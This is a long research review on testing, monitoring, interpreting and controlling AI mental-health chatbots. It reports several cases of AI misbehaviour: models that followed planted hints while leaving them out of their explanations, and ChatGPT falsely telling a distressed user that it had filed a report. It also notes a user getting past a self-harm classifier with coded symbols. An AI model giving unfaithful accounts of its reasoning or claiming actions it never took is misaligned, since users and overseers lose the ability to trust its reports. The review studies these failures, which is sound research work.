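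In interviews, the three psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their ratings. One looked first for possible harm. The second asked whether a reply would lead someone to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. The third emphasised culture and how little information an assistant has about its user. Jafari and colleagues therefore doubt that more practice would produce real agreement. The study can't show how common these views are, because it included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. It also can't show how consistent each psychiatrist's ratings were, because each rated every reply only once.

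VERA-MH's clinicians agreed far better, at 0.77, probably because they answered specific questions under shared instructions. But those instructions had already settled some of the dispute. Under them, an assistant is at fault if it fails to remind users that it is an AI, which is close to the stricter psychiatrist's position. High agreement shows that clinicians can apply this rule consistently, but it doesn't show that the rule is right, because the rubric's writers make that judgment for everyone who uses it.

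Jafari and colleagues recommend reporting expert agreement separately for each quality, asking experts to state their approach before they start, and keeping their ratings separate where they conflict. They would treat strong disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behaviour. For severe dangers, a developer could also use the lowest rating instead of the average to set its target, so that a reply fails if any clinician considers it dangerous. This would catch more harmful replies but would probably increase over-refusal.

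### What a transcript cannot show

Even if raters agreed perfectly about a transcript, they would not know what happened to the person. Morrin argues that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind. Psychiatrists' highest-risk patients are sometimes those who say least, and someone whose messages are disorganised may be in no danger. Some harms also leave little trace in the text. For example, a user may stay up until four every morning talking to an assistant and gradually stop seeing friends, even though all the replies are kind and sensible.

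A bad outcome can also look like success in a transcript. Many tests would pass an assistant that gives a crisis number, even if the user then closes the app and tells nobody.

Morrin proposes assessing users as well as the assistant's replies. After a short conversation, researchers could ask people how certain they are of a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they feel and how strongly they want to continue the conversation. They could later follow up on sleep, behaviour and whether the person contacted the help the assistant suggested. Supervised experiments could compare settings, such as how sycophantic the assistant is or how it ends a conversation.

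Morrin wants clinicians to report suspected cases of rarer and more serious harms and invite patients to donate their transcripts. With consent, researchers would link the transcripts to health records of hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm. They would remove identifying details, store identities separately and allow access only through secure systems. The aim is to learn how often such harms occur and how large they are, instead of relying on individual stories.

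Donated conversations will not be a random sample. People who had a dramatic experience may be more willing to donate, and some of those harmed most will be too ill to consent or will have died. Researchers would also need a comparison group to tell whether the assistant caused the harm.

These studies also take months, during which companies may replace the model. Tests on transcripts therefore remain the practical way to decide whether a new version is fit to release. Outcome studies can show which features of a transcript predict harm, and developers can then test for those features. At present, developers mostly rely on clinicians' judgement about which features matter.

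### Monitoring after release

Real users say things that test designers do not think of. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of Ash who had devised a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The app's safety classifier did not react when the user later mentioned only the symbols. Two of the four published safety tests that the researchers tried had also become too easy, with Ash and six general models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all scoring close to 100%.

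The researchers, most of whom work for Ash's maker, audited 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025. A language model screened each conversation four times and flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The safety classifier had already flagged 456. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash's conversational model had given crisis resources in 77 of the 80, so its training covered most of the cases the classifier missed. The three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

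That audit could not find conversations that the judge had also missed, so clinicians read another 600 chosen at random. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six. The researchers used the rule of three to calculate that failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations.

The 0.5% is limited evidence of how Ash responds to people at risk, because 594 of the 600 conversations gave it no opportunity to fail. An assistant that missed 39% of people at risk would still get all of the other six right about one time in 20. The 77 successes out of 80 are better evidence, though they cover only cases that the judge flagged. To measure failures among people at risk, a company needs enough of their conversations, so it has to read a very large random sample or deliberately look for such conversations.

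#### Silent updates and retesting

An assistant can change after its maker has tested it. Companies that build on another firm's model may receive an update without notice, a problem the FDA has also raised. Version names do not always show whether a model has changed. When Chacón Sartori ran EMPATH, OpenAI's system returned dated model versions, but Anthropic's and DeepSeek's returned only the general name requested. Belli and colleagues note that even a dated model may behave differently if the company changes the software that processes messages before or after the model.

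The test itself can also change. If a score falls by ten points, the assistant may have become worse, the judge may have become stricter, or the simulated users may have become more difficult. A developer can check the judge by having it rescore a fixed set of old conversations. Using freely downloadable models as judges and simulated users would also help, because the developer can keep an unchanged copy of each.

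Retesting is cheap enough to do often. Belli and colleagues estimated in May 2026 that a full VERA-MH run costs about $220 per assistant, so weekly runs would cost around $11,000 a year. It makes sense to repeat the test after every change to the model, system instructions, memory or safety classifier, and on a schedule in case of unannounced changes.

A test of 200 conversations can reveal a large deterioration but not a small one. If the rate of serious failures doubled from 1% to 2%, the expected number of failures would rise from two to four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting small changes in the rate of rare failures requires much larger tests or monitoring of real use.

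#### Incident reports

Users, families and clinicians can report harm that neither tests nor automated monitoring detected. The public AI Incident Database has entries on the deaths that led to the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI. These reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but they cannot show how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported. A rise in reports may mean that an assistant has become more dangerous, or only that it has more users or has been in the news.

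A report is most useful if the company can reconstruct what happened. That requires the date, the model version, the system instructions, any stored memories, the whole conversation and what happened to the person afterwards. An investigation usually needs both the company, which has most of these records, and the user or family, who know the outcome. With the user's consent and identifying details removed, developers can then turn the conversation into a test and run it on every later version.

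#### The cost to privacy

This monitoring requires people or software to read what users wrote in confidence. Having a model judge screen conversations first greatly reduces the number that people have to read. In the Ash audit, clinicians read 344 flagged conversations out of 20,000. They also read another 600 chosen at random, nearly all from users who had shown no sign of risk, because there was no other way to find out what the judge was missing.

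Removing names from conversations protects users only partly, since a story about a divorce, a small town and an unusual job can identify its author. Companies can limit the intrusion by taking small samples, deleting copies after review and keeping reviewers from learning who the users are. They could also ask users in advance whether clinicians may read some of their conversations. However, people with the most painful secrets may be the most likely to refuse, and a sample without them could make an assistant look safer than it is.

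## What must be interpretable, and to whom?

An assistant is interpretable to the extent that people can understand why it behaved as it did, and what they need to understand depends on their role. A user needs to know what the assistant is, what it has inferred about them and why it changed how it was responding. A reviewer, such as a clinician investigating a complaint, needs a record of which rule, classifier or source led to a reply. An engineer needs evidence of what inside the system caused the behaviour, because that is what they would have to change.

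Users often learn less than they need to. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could send individual messages on emotional topics to a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder reported that users otherwise got no notice. Someone in a painful conversation might notice the assistant suddenly become more guarded and think they had said something wrong.

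An assistant can also make inferences about users without their knowledge, which leaves them unable to correct mistakes. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), people talked for a month with a chatbot called Day before researchers showed them the psychological profiles it had been using.

The audiences for interpretability sometimes overlap. *Neural Transparency* (2025) describes an interface for ordinary people who are building an emotional-support chatbot. It uses the model's internal activity to show them how the chatbot is likely to behave.

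### *The Agony of Opacity*

Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *The Agony of Opacity*, argue that people in severe distress need a higher standard of interpretability than other chatbot users. They write that mental healthcare has often treated people without telling them why. A family doctor may ask about suicidal thoughts without explaining what will happen to the answer. Therapy clients may not know why a therapist asks certain questions, and hospitals may admit people against their will without clearly explaining why. Some patients first learn that they received a service when the bill arrives. A chatbot adds another system whose decisions people in distress cannot see.

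Distress also changes how people take in an explanation. According to research that Pendse and colleagues review, distressed people notice more threats, read neutral information as negative or as being about them, and find new information harder to process. They are also more likely to accept information as fact and act on it, particularly if it seems to come from an authority. One user in an interview study they cite called ChatGPT's advice "pure science". A distressed user may therefore take in only the alarming part of a long explanation, or trust a bad reply more because it came with reasons.

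Pendse and colleagues propose *reflective interpretability*, under which users should be able to understand how a reply came about and know the fixed limits of the support, including what triggers them. The assistant should also encourage users to decide for themselves what a reply means for their lives. They base this on informed consent, which in mental healthcare has grown from a warning about risks into a continuing conversation about what the person wants.

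The paper adapts four practices from mental healthcare:

- **Role induction.** Therapists explain at the start what they can offer and where their role ends. An assistant would do the same when a conversation turns to mental health, then ask what support the user wants.
- **Advance directives.** Users would describe in advance what a crisis looks like for them and who or what helps. The assistant could later suggest calling a friend they had named.
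- **Titration.** Psychiatrists adjust a drug's dose according to the patient's feedback. An assistant would ask which approaches help, and could show how its reply would differ under another kind of therapy.
- **Recourse.** Users could report a harmful conversation to staff who would investigate and tell them what went wrong.

Role induction and recourse suit a non-diagnostic assistant best. Titration is riskier because an assistant that helps a user choose between therapies is close to recommending treatment. Advance directives require people to share very sensitive information, though Pendse and colleagues would make them optional. They argue for all four mainly by analogy and have not tested them with users. They also acknowledge that people like chatbots partly because it is possible to start talking right away, so extra steps might put off some people who need support.

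### A crisis message, explained to three people

Suppose a woman who looks after her father has been telling an assistant how exhausted she is. When she writes, "I can't do this any more", a banner with a crisis line interrupts the conversation. A safety classifier, not the model she was talking to, triggered the banner.

| Audience | What they should be able to learn |
|---|---|
| The user | An automated system reacted to something that can be a sign of suicidal thoughts, and it may be wrong. She can get help now or carry on talking. She can also find out whether anyone will read the conversation. |
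| A reviewer | Which message triggered the banner, the classifier's version, score and threshold, the rule that selected the banner, which helpline it displayed, and what the model wrote next |
| An engineer | Which words or internal features raised the score, and whether similar messages from other tired carers do the same |

A clumsy explanation of a risk flag could amount to a clinical judgement. "We have detected that you are at high risk of suicide" states a conclusion about the user based on one ambiguous sentence. "Your messages show signs of severe depression" is worse because it names a condition. When few users are at risk, most such flags are false alarms, so either statement would usually be wrong, but a distressed reader may still believe it.

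A better message would explain what triggered it without assuming what she meant: "This appeared because 'I can't do this any more' sometimes means that someone is thinking about suicide. I can't tell whether that's what you meant. Is it?" The crisis line would stay on the screen, and she could reply that she meant caregiving.

Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* takes a similar approach. It attributes the banner to a separate detection system and says the banner appears when a conversation "touches on topics" that may relate to distress or suicide. Users can dismiss the banner, and their choice doesn't affect their account. The cautious wording is also accurate, because Anthropic designed the system to react to fiction about suicide and to people asking how to help someone else. But this explanation is on a help page, which few people in a crisis will look for.

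She might instead ask the assistant why the banner appeared. If the model has no record of the classifier's decision, its explanation will be a guess, possibly about her state of mind. The product could avoid this by giving the model a short, factual note about what happened.

Sometimes people other than the user need an explanation too. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature that can alert someone the user has chosen. ChatGPT tells the user when it has flagged a conversation for human review. If the reviewers see a serious concern, the contact is told only that suicide came up in a worrying way, and receives no transcript. The sample notice also warns that the system may have misread the conversation. Without that warning, the contact may treat the alert as a confirmed finding.

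An explanation can give the user too much detail. A full list of trigger phrases would help people contest a mistake, but it would also help them hide suicidal thoughts from the classifier. Too little detail can also lead people to evade safety measures. Pendse and colleagues describe studies in which users felt rejected by measures they did not understand and then found ways around them. They also warn against showing a model's unedited reasoning, because a line about persuading the user to change their beliefs could make someone feel manipulated or treated as a case.

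An explanation should also help the person act. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 people who had turned to AI in a mental-health crisis and interviewed 16 experts. They concluded that a responsible intervention makes the user more prepared to take a positive step and less likely to take a harmful one. By that standard, a brief explanation with a working telephone number is better than a long explanation of the classifier.

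### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

When a user asks an assistant why it gave an answer, the model generates an explanation in much the same way as any other text. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it names what influenced the answer. They usually test this by changing something in the question, then checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

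In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers added a hint stating flatly that a wrong answer was correct, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it in about half of cases. Following such a direct hint was partly obedience, but an explanation that leaves it out still misleads the reader.

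The researchers also removed, one at a time, the details in the question that the models' reasoning relied on. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because a question may contain several clues that are each enough to support the answer.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can be more informative than the answer. Young (2026) tested 12 such models with freely available weights in *Lie to Me*. When a hint changed a model's answer, how often the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning ranged from 39.7% (Seed 1.6 Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale). The average was 53.9% for hints designed to invite sycophancy. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that many users read. The exact rates are uncertain because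 Young found that three ways of scoring the same responses differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

These were exam questions, but the problem probably extends to emotional support. If a user hopes that his low mood is only winter tiredness, an assistant may agree because he hopes so, but give the short days as its reason. Explanations based on symptoms may be especially unreliable. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical AI, found that only 19.2% of the symptoms that models cited had driven the answer, compared with 31.8% of the anatomical findings. The paper recommends treating such explanations as hypotheses.

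Developers can make models' explanations more faithful to some extent. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that inserts a detail into a question and rewards the model for mentioning that detail only if it changed the decision, so listing every possible influence earns no extra reward. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. However, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit models' explanations of themselves, partly because a model's output varies between runs and asking for an explanation can change the decision.

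An explanation can increase trust even when it has no bearing on the advice. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that displayed a few lines of "thinking" for five seconds before giving advice. The researchers generated the advice in the same way for everyone, but people found the chatbot warmer when it promised empathy in those lines, and more competent and trustworthy when it promised evidence-based expertise.

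#### Logs and sources

For most purposes, a logged decision or a cited source is more useful than a reason the model generates afterwards.

| Kind of explanation | Example | What it establishes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated reason | "I suggested a break because you sounded tired." | What the model wrote when asked | It may omit the real cause |
| Logged decision | The classifier scored the message 0.91, and the banner appears above 0.80 | What the software did, and in what order | It doesn't show why the score was 0.91 |
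| Cited source | A link to a health service's page on sleep | Where the user can check a claim | The model may have misread the page or not used it |

*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people can hardly verify a model's explanation of itself without outside sources. A citation lets the user check the advice, even if it reveals little about how the model produced that advice. Cox and colleagues cite a study in which users were more satisfied with references than with step-by-step reasoning or no explanation.

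Logs are better than citations for explaining interruptions and switches between models, because separate software often decides when these happen and can record each decision exactly. Neither logs nor citations explain why a model used a cold phrase or agreed with a mistaken belief, so engineers still have to investigate that.

### Detecting distress in a way people can check

A classifier that reports only "high risk" gives a reviewer no evidence to check. If it also highlights the words that support its conclusion, the reviewer may notice that those words are a song lyric. In a 2026 research competition, entrants had to assign a suicide-risk level to each Reddit post, extract the phrases that supported that level, and identify risk factors and protective factors (*Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, 2026).

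*Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes one entry, developed using 1,635 labelled posts by 153 people. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases a system finds with the share of its detections that are right, and where 1 is a perfect score.

| Task | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Risk level, in four categories | 0.81 |
| Supporting phrases | 0.76 |
| 24 psychosocial factors, such as substance use or a sense of responsibility | 0.56 |

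The system is therefore fairly good at judging how serious a post is and much worse at identifying the factors behind it. An assistant that told users which factors it had detected would often be wrong about their lives. Results from public posts also may not apply to private conversations, where people reveal things gradually.

The highlighted phrases may not explain the risk level, because one model assigns the level and another selects the phrases. A phrase can be good evidence of danger without having influenced the risk model. The system also deletes all the phrases whenever the risk model chooses the lowest category. If the model puts a dangerous post in that category, the reviewer loses the phrases that might have exposed the mistake.

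Looking inside a classifier can reveal gaps that its accuracy score hides. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026) explains that a classifier may treat a topic common in its training posts, such as relationship problems, as sufficient evidence of suicidal thoughts, and may respond too weakly to rarer topics, such as immigration. When the researchers added synthetic posts on neglected topics, the classifier represented immigration, family problems and financial crises more distinctly. Their measure shows how distinctly the classifier represents these topics, but not whether it uses them in its decisions.

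Researchers can also estimate how distressed a model treats its user as being. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) trained simple classifiers called probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, then fed the models real Reddit posts a piece at a time. As the distress level read from Llama rose from lowest to highest, the share of its replies that taught the user something fell from 35.8% to 8.3%. OLMo also taught less. When a 16-year-old expecting a child said he didn't know what to buy or where to find parenting courses, Llama ended its reply by assuring him that he would be an amazing dad.

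An engineer could use this finding to check whether an assistant stops giving practical help when people are upset. The finding does not prove that the internal estimate caused the change, and the estimates were higher than human ratings of the same posts. A user who saw "distress: moderate" would be reading an unvalidated clinical label.

A system can also keep its notes in ordinary language. *PsyProbe* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records a user's problem, what may have caused it, what keeps it going and what protects the person, then plans its next question. The researchers tested it with 27 people in Korea. A reviewer can read such notes easily, but they closely resemble a therapist's case formulation. A non-diagnostic assistant would do better to record what the user said and asked for, without a theory of why they feel that way.

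### Is it enough to test behaviour?

Sceptics can argue that explanations are secondary because a suicidal person needs a good reply, and developers can test replies without understanding the model. Research has also rarely shown that explanations help anyone. A review cited by Pendse and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of papers on explainability and interpretability tested whether people could understand the results. The three models in Afolabi and colleagues' study answered 86% to 92% of the unaltered questions correctly, however unreliable their stated reasons were.

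*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, October 2026) provides some of the best evidence for this view. The study tested eight models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on social-media posts that disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Giving the models a written protocol developed with clinicians significantly reduced risky replies in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts). Using the protocol required no knowledge of the models' internals. Telling the models what kind of post they were reading did not reliably help, and on the largest set it made four of the eight riskier. Another model, GPT-5 nano, judged the replies, so the results show better compliance with a rubric but don't establish that people would fare better.

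The same study shows how an internal explanation can lead an engineer to a repair whose risks only a test of behaviour can reveal. In two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, a general mechanism for refusing harmful requests also contributed to refusals of people who had disclosed suicidal thoughts. Suppressing this mechanism made the models engage more, but the share of risky replies rose in five of six comparisons, in one case from 44.7% to 71.4%.

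The main reply to the sceptics is that no test catches every error, and people cannot contest or repair an error they cannot trace. Pendse and colleagues describe a man who felt that ChatGPT had misled him into delusions of saving the world. He tried to report this so that OpenAI could protect other users. ChatGPT gave him the false impression that it had filed a report, and the company's support team sent stock replies about personalisation settings and hallucinations. He could not tell whether anyone able to change the system had read his complaint.

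Testing can also reveal a fault without showing what to fix. Ramaswamy and colleagues, for example, could not find out why normal blood test results made ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappear. A log could have shown whether the classifier had given the message a low score or another rule had blocked the banner, two faults that need different repairs.

The sceptics are right that test results should count for more than explanations when a company decides whether to release an assistant. A convincing account of a model's reasoning cannot make up for bad replies, and current methods cannot guarantee that the account is true. But this is a weak argument against keeping logs or telling users why a conversation changed, because neither requires that guarantee. With both in place, the woman caring for her father could report that the banner was based on a misreading of her message. A reviewer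 could find the message and its score, and an engineer could test whether the classifier makes the same mistake with other exhausted carers.

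## How can an assistant be kept within its role?

An assistant is controllable if its designers, overseers and users can set limits that hold throughout a conversation. A designer may want it never to name a condition, a clinician on call may need to stop a conversation and take over, and a user may want it to listen without giving advice. A limit that lasts for only five messages is of little use, because a user who has slept badly for three weeks may not ask about depression until the fiftieth message. Developers usually combine several controls because they fail in different ways.

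### A written scope and published rules

A written scope states what the assistant does, what it leaves to professionals, and how it handles requests that fall in between. For example, it might allow general information about antidepressants but no advice about a user's own dose. Testers can check the assistant's replies against the scope. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of a generative version of Woebot did this before a trial. They tested it with up to 42 invented users, required that it never give clinical advice, make a diagnosis or use offensive language, and found no violations. A scope fails if it is too vague to test, such as "be supportive and safe", or if nobody builds it into the product.

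Training can turn a scope into the model's usual behaviour. The developer writes rules, then rewards replies that follow them. OpenAI publishes its rules in a document called the *Model Spec*. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gives each rule a level of authority, which determines who can change it:

- Nobody can override root rules, which include avoiding direct physical harm to people.
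- Only OpenAI can change system rules.
- Companies that build products on the model can change developer-level rules, but their users cannot.
- Users and those companies can both change user-level rules.
- Guidelines can give way to the context, even if nobody asks.

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists the levels of some rules in the February 2025 version. Supporting users in mental-health discussions was a user-level rule. Giving information but not regulated advice, such as medical advice, was a developer-level rule. A user could not override the second rule, but a company building a wellbeing app could.

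Training makes a model likely to follow a rule but does not guarantee that it will. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering every part of the Model Spec that concerns text. GPT-4o complied in 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. The conversations were simple and everyday, and GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would behave with a distressed user who is still pressing for a diagnosis after 60 messages.

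OpenAI reported a much larger improvement on a narrower problem, emotional dependence. According to The Decoder, an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of test conversations about it in October 2025, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI said it would add emotional dependence to its standard safety tests.

#### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules compare

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update to the *Model Spec* added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and clarified the rules for handling false or unsupported premises. The new section should discourage a model from posing as a therapist, and the clarified rules are relevant to users with delusions.

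Anthropic publishes the system instructions for Claude's web and mobile apps. *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) quotes the user wellbeing part of the instructions for Claude Opus 4.7. Under these instructions, Claude should use accurate psychological terms where relevant and avoid supporting self-destructive behaviour, including very harsh self-criticism, even if the user asks. The instructions also rule out particular coping techniques for people who self-harm.

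| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Where the published rules apply | ChatGPT and products that other companies build on its models, though those companies can change some rules | The quoted instructions apply only to Claude's own apps |
| How users learn of crisis services | The model names a service for the user's country | A separate classifier triggers a banner |
| When a user wants something unhealthy | Maximise the user's autonomy as far as is safe | Avoid supporting it, and in unclear cases steer towards a healthy approach |

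A company that builds a wellbeing app on Claude therefore has to write its own version of the wellbeing instructions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's crisis procedures also have different weaknesses. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to suggest 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and a helpline directory elsewhere, but the model can leave this out of a reply. Anthropic's banner appears regardless of what the model writes, but only if the classifier detects the danger. Anthropic may also offer a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments of suicidal thinking.

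The difference over autonomy might matter when a man asks the assistant to insult him because he thinks it will motivate him. Claude is instructed to avoid this, while OpenAI's general principle gives more weight to his wishes. The two models might still give him similar replies, even though the documents differ.

In March 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and continued to do so when they pushed back or changed the subject. But Common Sense Media also found that Claude could not reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone elsewhere, and advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support. A rule with a clear trigger, such as a sign of self-harm, seems easier to enforce than one that requires the assistant to balance different kinds of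 response.

### System instructions

System instructions are the quickest control to add, because an operator can write a rule, such as a ban on diagnosis, in minutes. They work best for situations the operator has anticipated. HopeBot, one of the chatbots in Olisaeloka and colleagues' review, used instructions to make GPT-3.5 Turbo ask the PHQ-9 questions in order and apply the scoring rules. It responded to simulated suicidal messages with generic assurances instead of directing the user to emergency care.

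Models can also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models kept to an assigned persona much less closely after only a few turns, because they gave less attention to the instructions. An operator can repeat important instructions later in the conversation, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them.

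### Expert-written paths and vetted sources

With an expert-written path, a clinician writes the steps of an exercise and the model handles only the conversation around them. This stops the model from inventing a treatment programme. The generative Woebot and Clare, a wellbeing chatbot in the review, both used this approach, matching users' messages to prepared exercises or answers. The approach fails when no path fits the user's needs or when the software chooses the wrong one.

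Restricting an assistant to vetted sources limits the facts it uses, not the order of the conversation. Woebot used its model only when its library of approved material had no direct answer, and another chatbot, TeaBot, could decline to answer when its confidence was low. These limits are meant to prevent errors such as citing articles that do not exist, as one chatbot in the review did.

An assistant can overstep its role even when its source is accurate. If it uses a correct leaflet about panic attacks to explain a user's chest pain, it has drawn a clinical conclusion. VCounselor, also in the review, matched users' statements to material from the DSM-5, the diagnostic manual. The manual is reliable, but using it moves the conversation towards diagnosis.

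### Classifiers and people who take over

A safety classifier can change who or what answers a message. In a personal assistant developed by Vossen and colleagues, a message about suicide or self-harm bypassed ChatGPT, and the user received prewritten text with crisis lines. Woebot used one classifier to check incoming messages and others to check the model's replies for hateful, sexually violent or self-harm language.

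This prevents the model from improvising at the most dangerous moment, but only if the classifier detects that moment. Because real danger is rare, most alarms will be false. A classifier that reads one message at a time can also miss danger if a question seems harmless on its own but not alongside the user's earlier messages. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to connect signs of danger across messages without overreacting in ordinary conversations.

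Human escalation means that a person reviews the conversation or takes over. Therapists using ExpandXR, which places AI characters in augmented-reality exposure exercises, could watch throughout and end a scenario at any time. Clare's makers deliberately set its filter to flag too much and had people check the results. A person can correct mistakes that every automated control has missed, but only if someone is on duty and has time to read the conversation.

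### Limits on time and memory

The longer a conversation runs, the more opportunity an assistant has to drift from its role and a user has to become absorbed. ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, but users can ignore the suggestion. A fixed cut-off is harder to evade, but it may end the conversation just as someone begins to disclose something painful.

Limiting memory stops an assistant from carrying a delusion or an exclusive friendship from one day to the next, but it can also make the assistant lose the information that someone is in danger. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software drops part of it, favouring the newest and most relevant material. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know this has happened. If someone mentions suicidal thoughts at the start and asks an ambiguous question 300 messages later, the model may no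 longer have the first message.

A developer could keep a brief safety note and discard the rest of the conversation. But that note would be a stored record of a person's mental health, and if it were wrong, it could make the assistant treat every later sad remark as a crisis.

### Which controls are common, and which have researchers tested?

Developers have focused on controlling the model and much less on what happens once people use it. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of purpose-built generative mental-health chatbots. In twelve, developers trained a model further on chosen data, usually counselling or therapy dialogues, and nine reported using written instructions as a safeguard. Four of the chatbots drew on vetted sources. Most studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot, and several chatbots had no detailed crisis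 procedure.

Only two of the 21 studies, the Woebot and Therabot trials, formally monitored harmful events, and none defined what would count as one. The Woebot trial recorded four instances of undesired behaviour and no serious harm. When a study reports no harm, the reason may be that nobody checked for it.

The reviewers conclude that systems with several layers appeared to outperform simpler ones, and that those relying mainly on instructions had the most visible failures. This is plausible, but the studies were not designed to compare controls. They used different models and participants, and five excluded people with suicidal thoughts. One of the few comparisons involved Limbic Care, whose makers added their own software to GPT-4 to interpret messages and keep conversations safe. Clinicians rated the version with this layer higher for its relationship with the user and its overall performance,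 but these ratings do not measure how often it prevented harm.

A broader review by Bucher, Egger and colleagues, *It's Not Only Attention We Need*, found the same gap. It covered 55 studies of language models in mental health care published up to April 2025. Most tested technical feasibility, and few evaluated safety.

### A wellness chatbot under supervision

*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes an iPhone app that combined several of these controls. Spring Health, the company behind the VERA-MH test, developed the app and piloted it between September and November 2025. The chatbot had system instructions to avoid diagnosis and prescriptive advice. A classifier scanned conversations in real time for signs that users might harm themselves or others, or be harmed by someone else. Clinicians reviewed every flagged conversation within two hours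 and decided whether to phone the user.

The 125 participants used the chatbot for two weeks. The classifier flagged ten of them (8%): five for possible self-harm, two for harm to others and three for harm from others. None met the threshold for a phone call. The self-harm alerts came either from remarks about death in other contexts, such as panic attacks or the loss of loved ones, or from risk factors such as feeling like a burden. The company had deliberately made the classifier very sensitive.

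Ten reviews are manageable, but at the same rate, a million users would generate 80,000 in two weeks. The pilot also provides little evidence of how the classifier would handle real danger. The researchers excluded anyone with recent suicidal thoughts, serious mental illness or a current therapist, and only 184 of the 3,406 people screened were eligible. The researchers report no check of unflagged conversations, so it is unknown whether the classifier missed anything.

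The results also don't show whether the instructions worked. The classifier screened for danger to or from users, and the paper doesn't report how many replies named a condition or recommended a treatment. Participants exchanged a median of 157 messages and replies with the chatbot, which would have been enough to count them.

Symptoms of depression and anxiety both fell by about a third of a standard deviation among people who had at least mild symptoms at the start. The study had no comparison group, and people who join a study when they feel bad often feel better two weeks later anyway. Participants could also earn up to $275, partly for using the app.

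The participants' complaints are better evidence of the drawbacks of control. Many called the chatbot repetitive, and only about 40% agreed that its replies helped their mental health. Some in the first group wanted more guidance on how long to talk, so the company introduced timed sessions, but later groups were frustrated when the timer cut off a discussion. The researchers attribute part of the problem to a trade-off between safety limits and natural conversation, and part to users expecting immediate advice from a chatbot designed to ask reflective questions. They did not test a less restricted version, so the repetition may have had another cause, such as the prototype being unfinished.

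### Do warnings change what users intend to do?

A warning limits what users expect from an assistant, not what the assistant does. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested two short messages with 768 college students in China in March and April 2026. One was a promise to protect personal information, and the other was a warning that the chatbot could not replace diagnosis, therapy, crisis help or medical treatment. Each student read a description of a fictional university chatbot that included one message, both or neither, chosen at random, and then rated statements from 1 to 5.

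| Average rating | Neither message | Privacy only | Warning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that takes account of the chatbot's limits | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.49 | 3.98 |
| Intention to use it as a supplement | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |
| Risk of relying on it too much | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help when needed | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |

The warning raised intentions to seek help and lowered the risk of overreliance, while the privacy promise had much smaller effects on both. The warning also did not reduce students' trust in the chatbot, which is evidence against the worry that an honest warning will drive people away.

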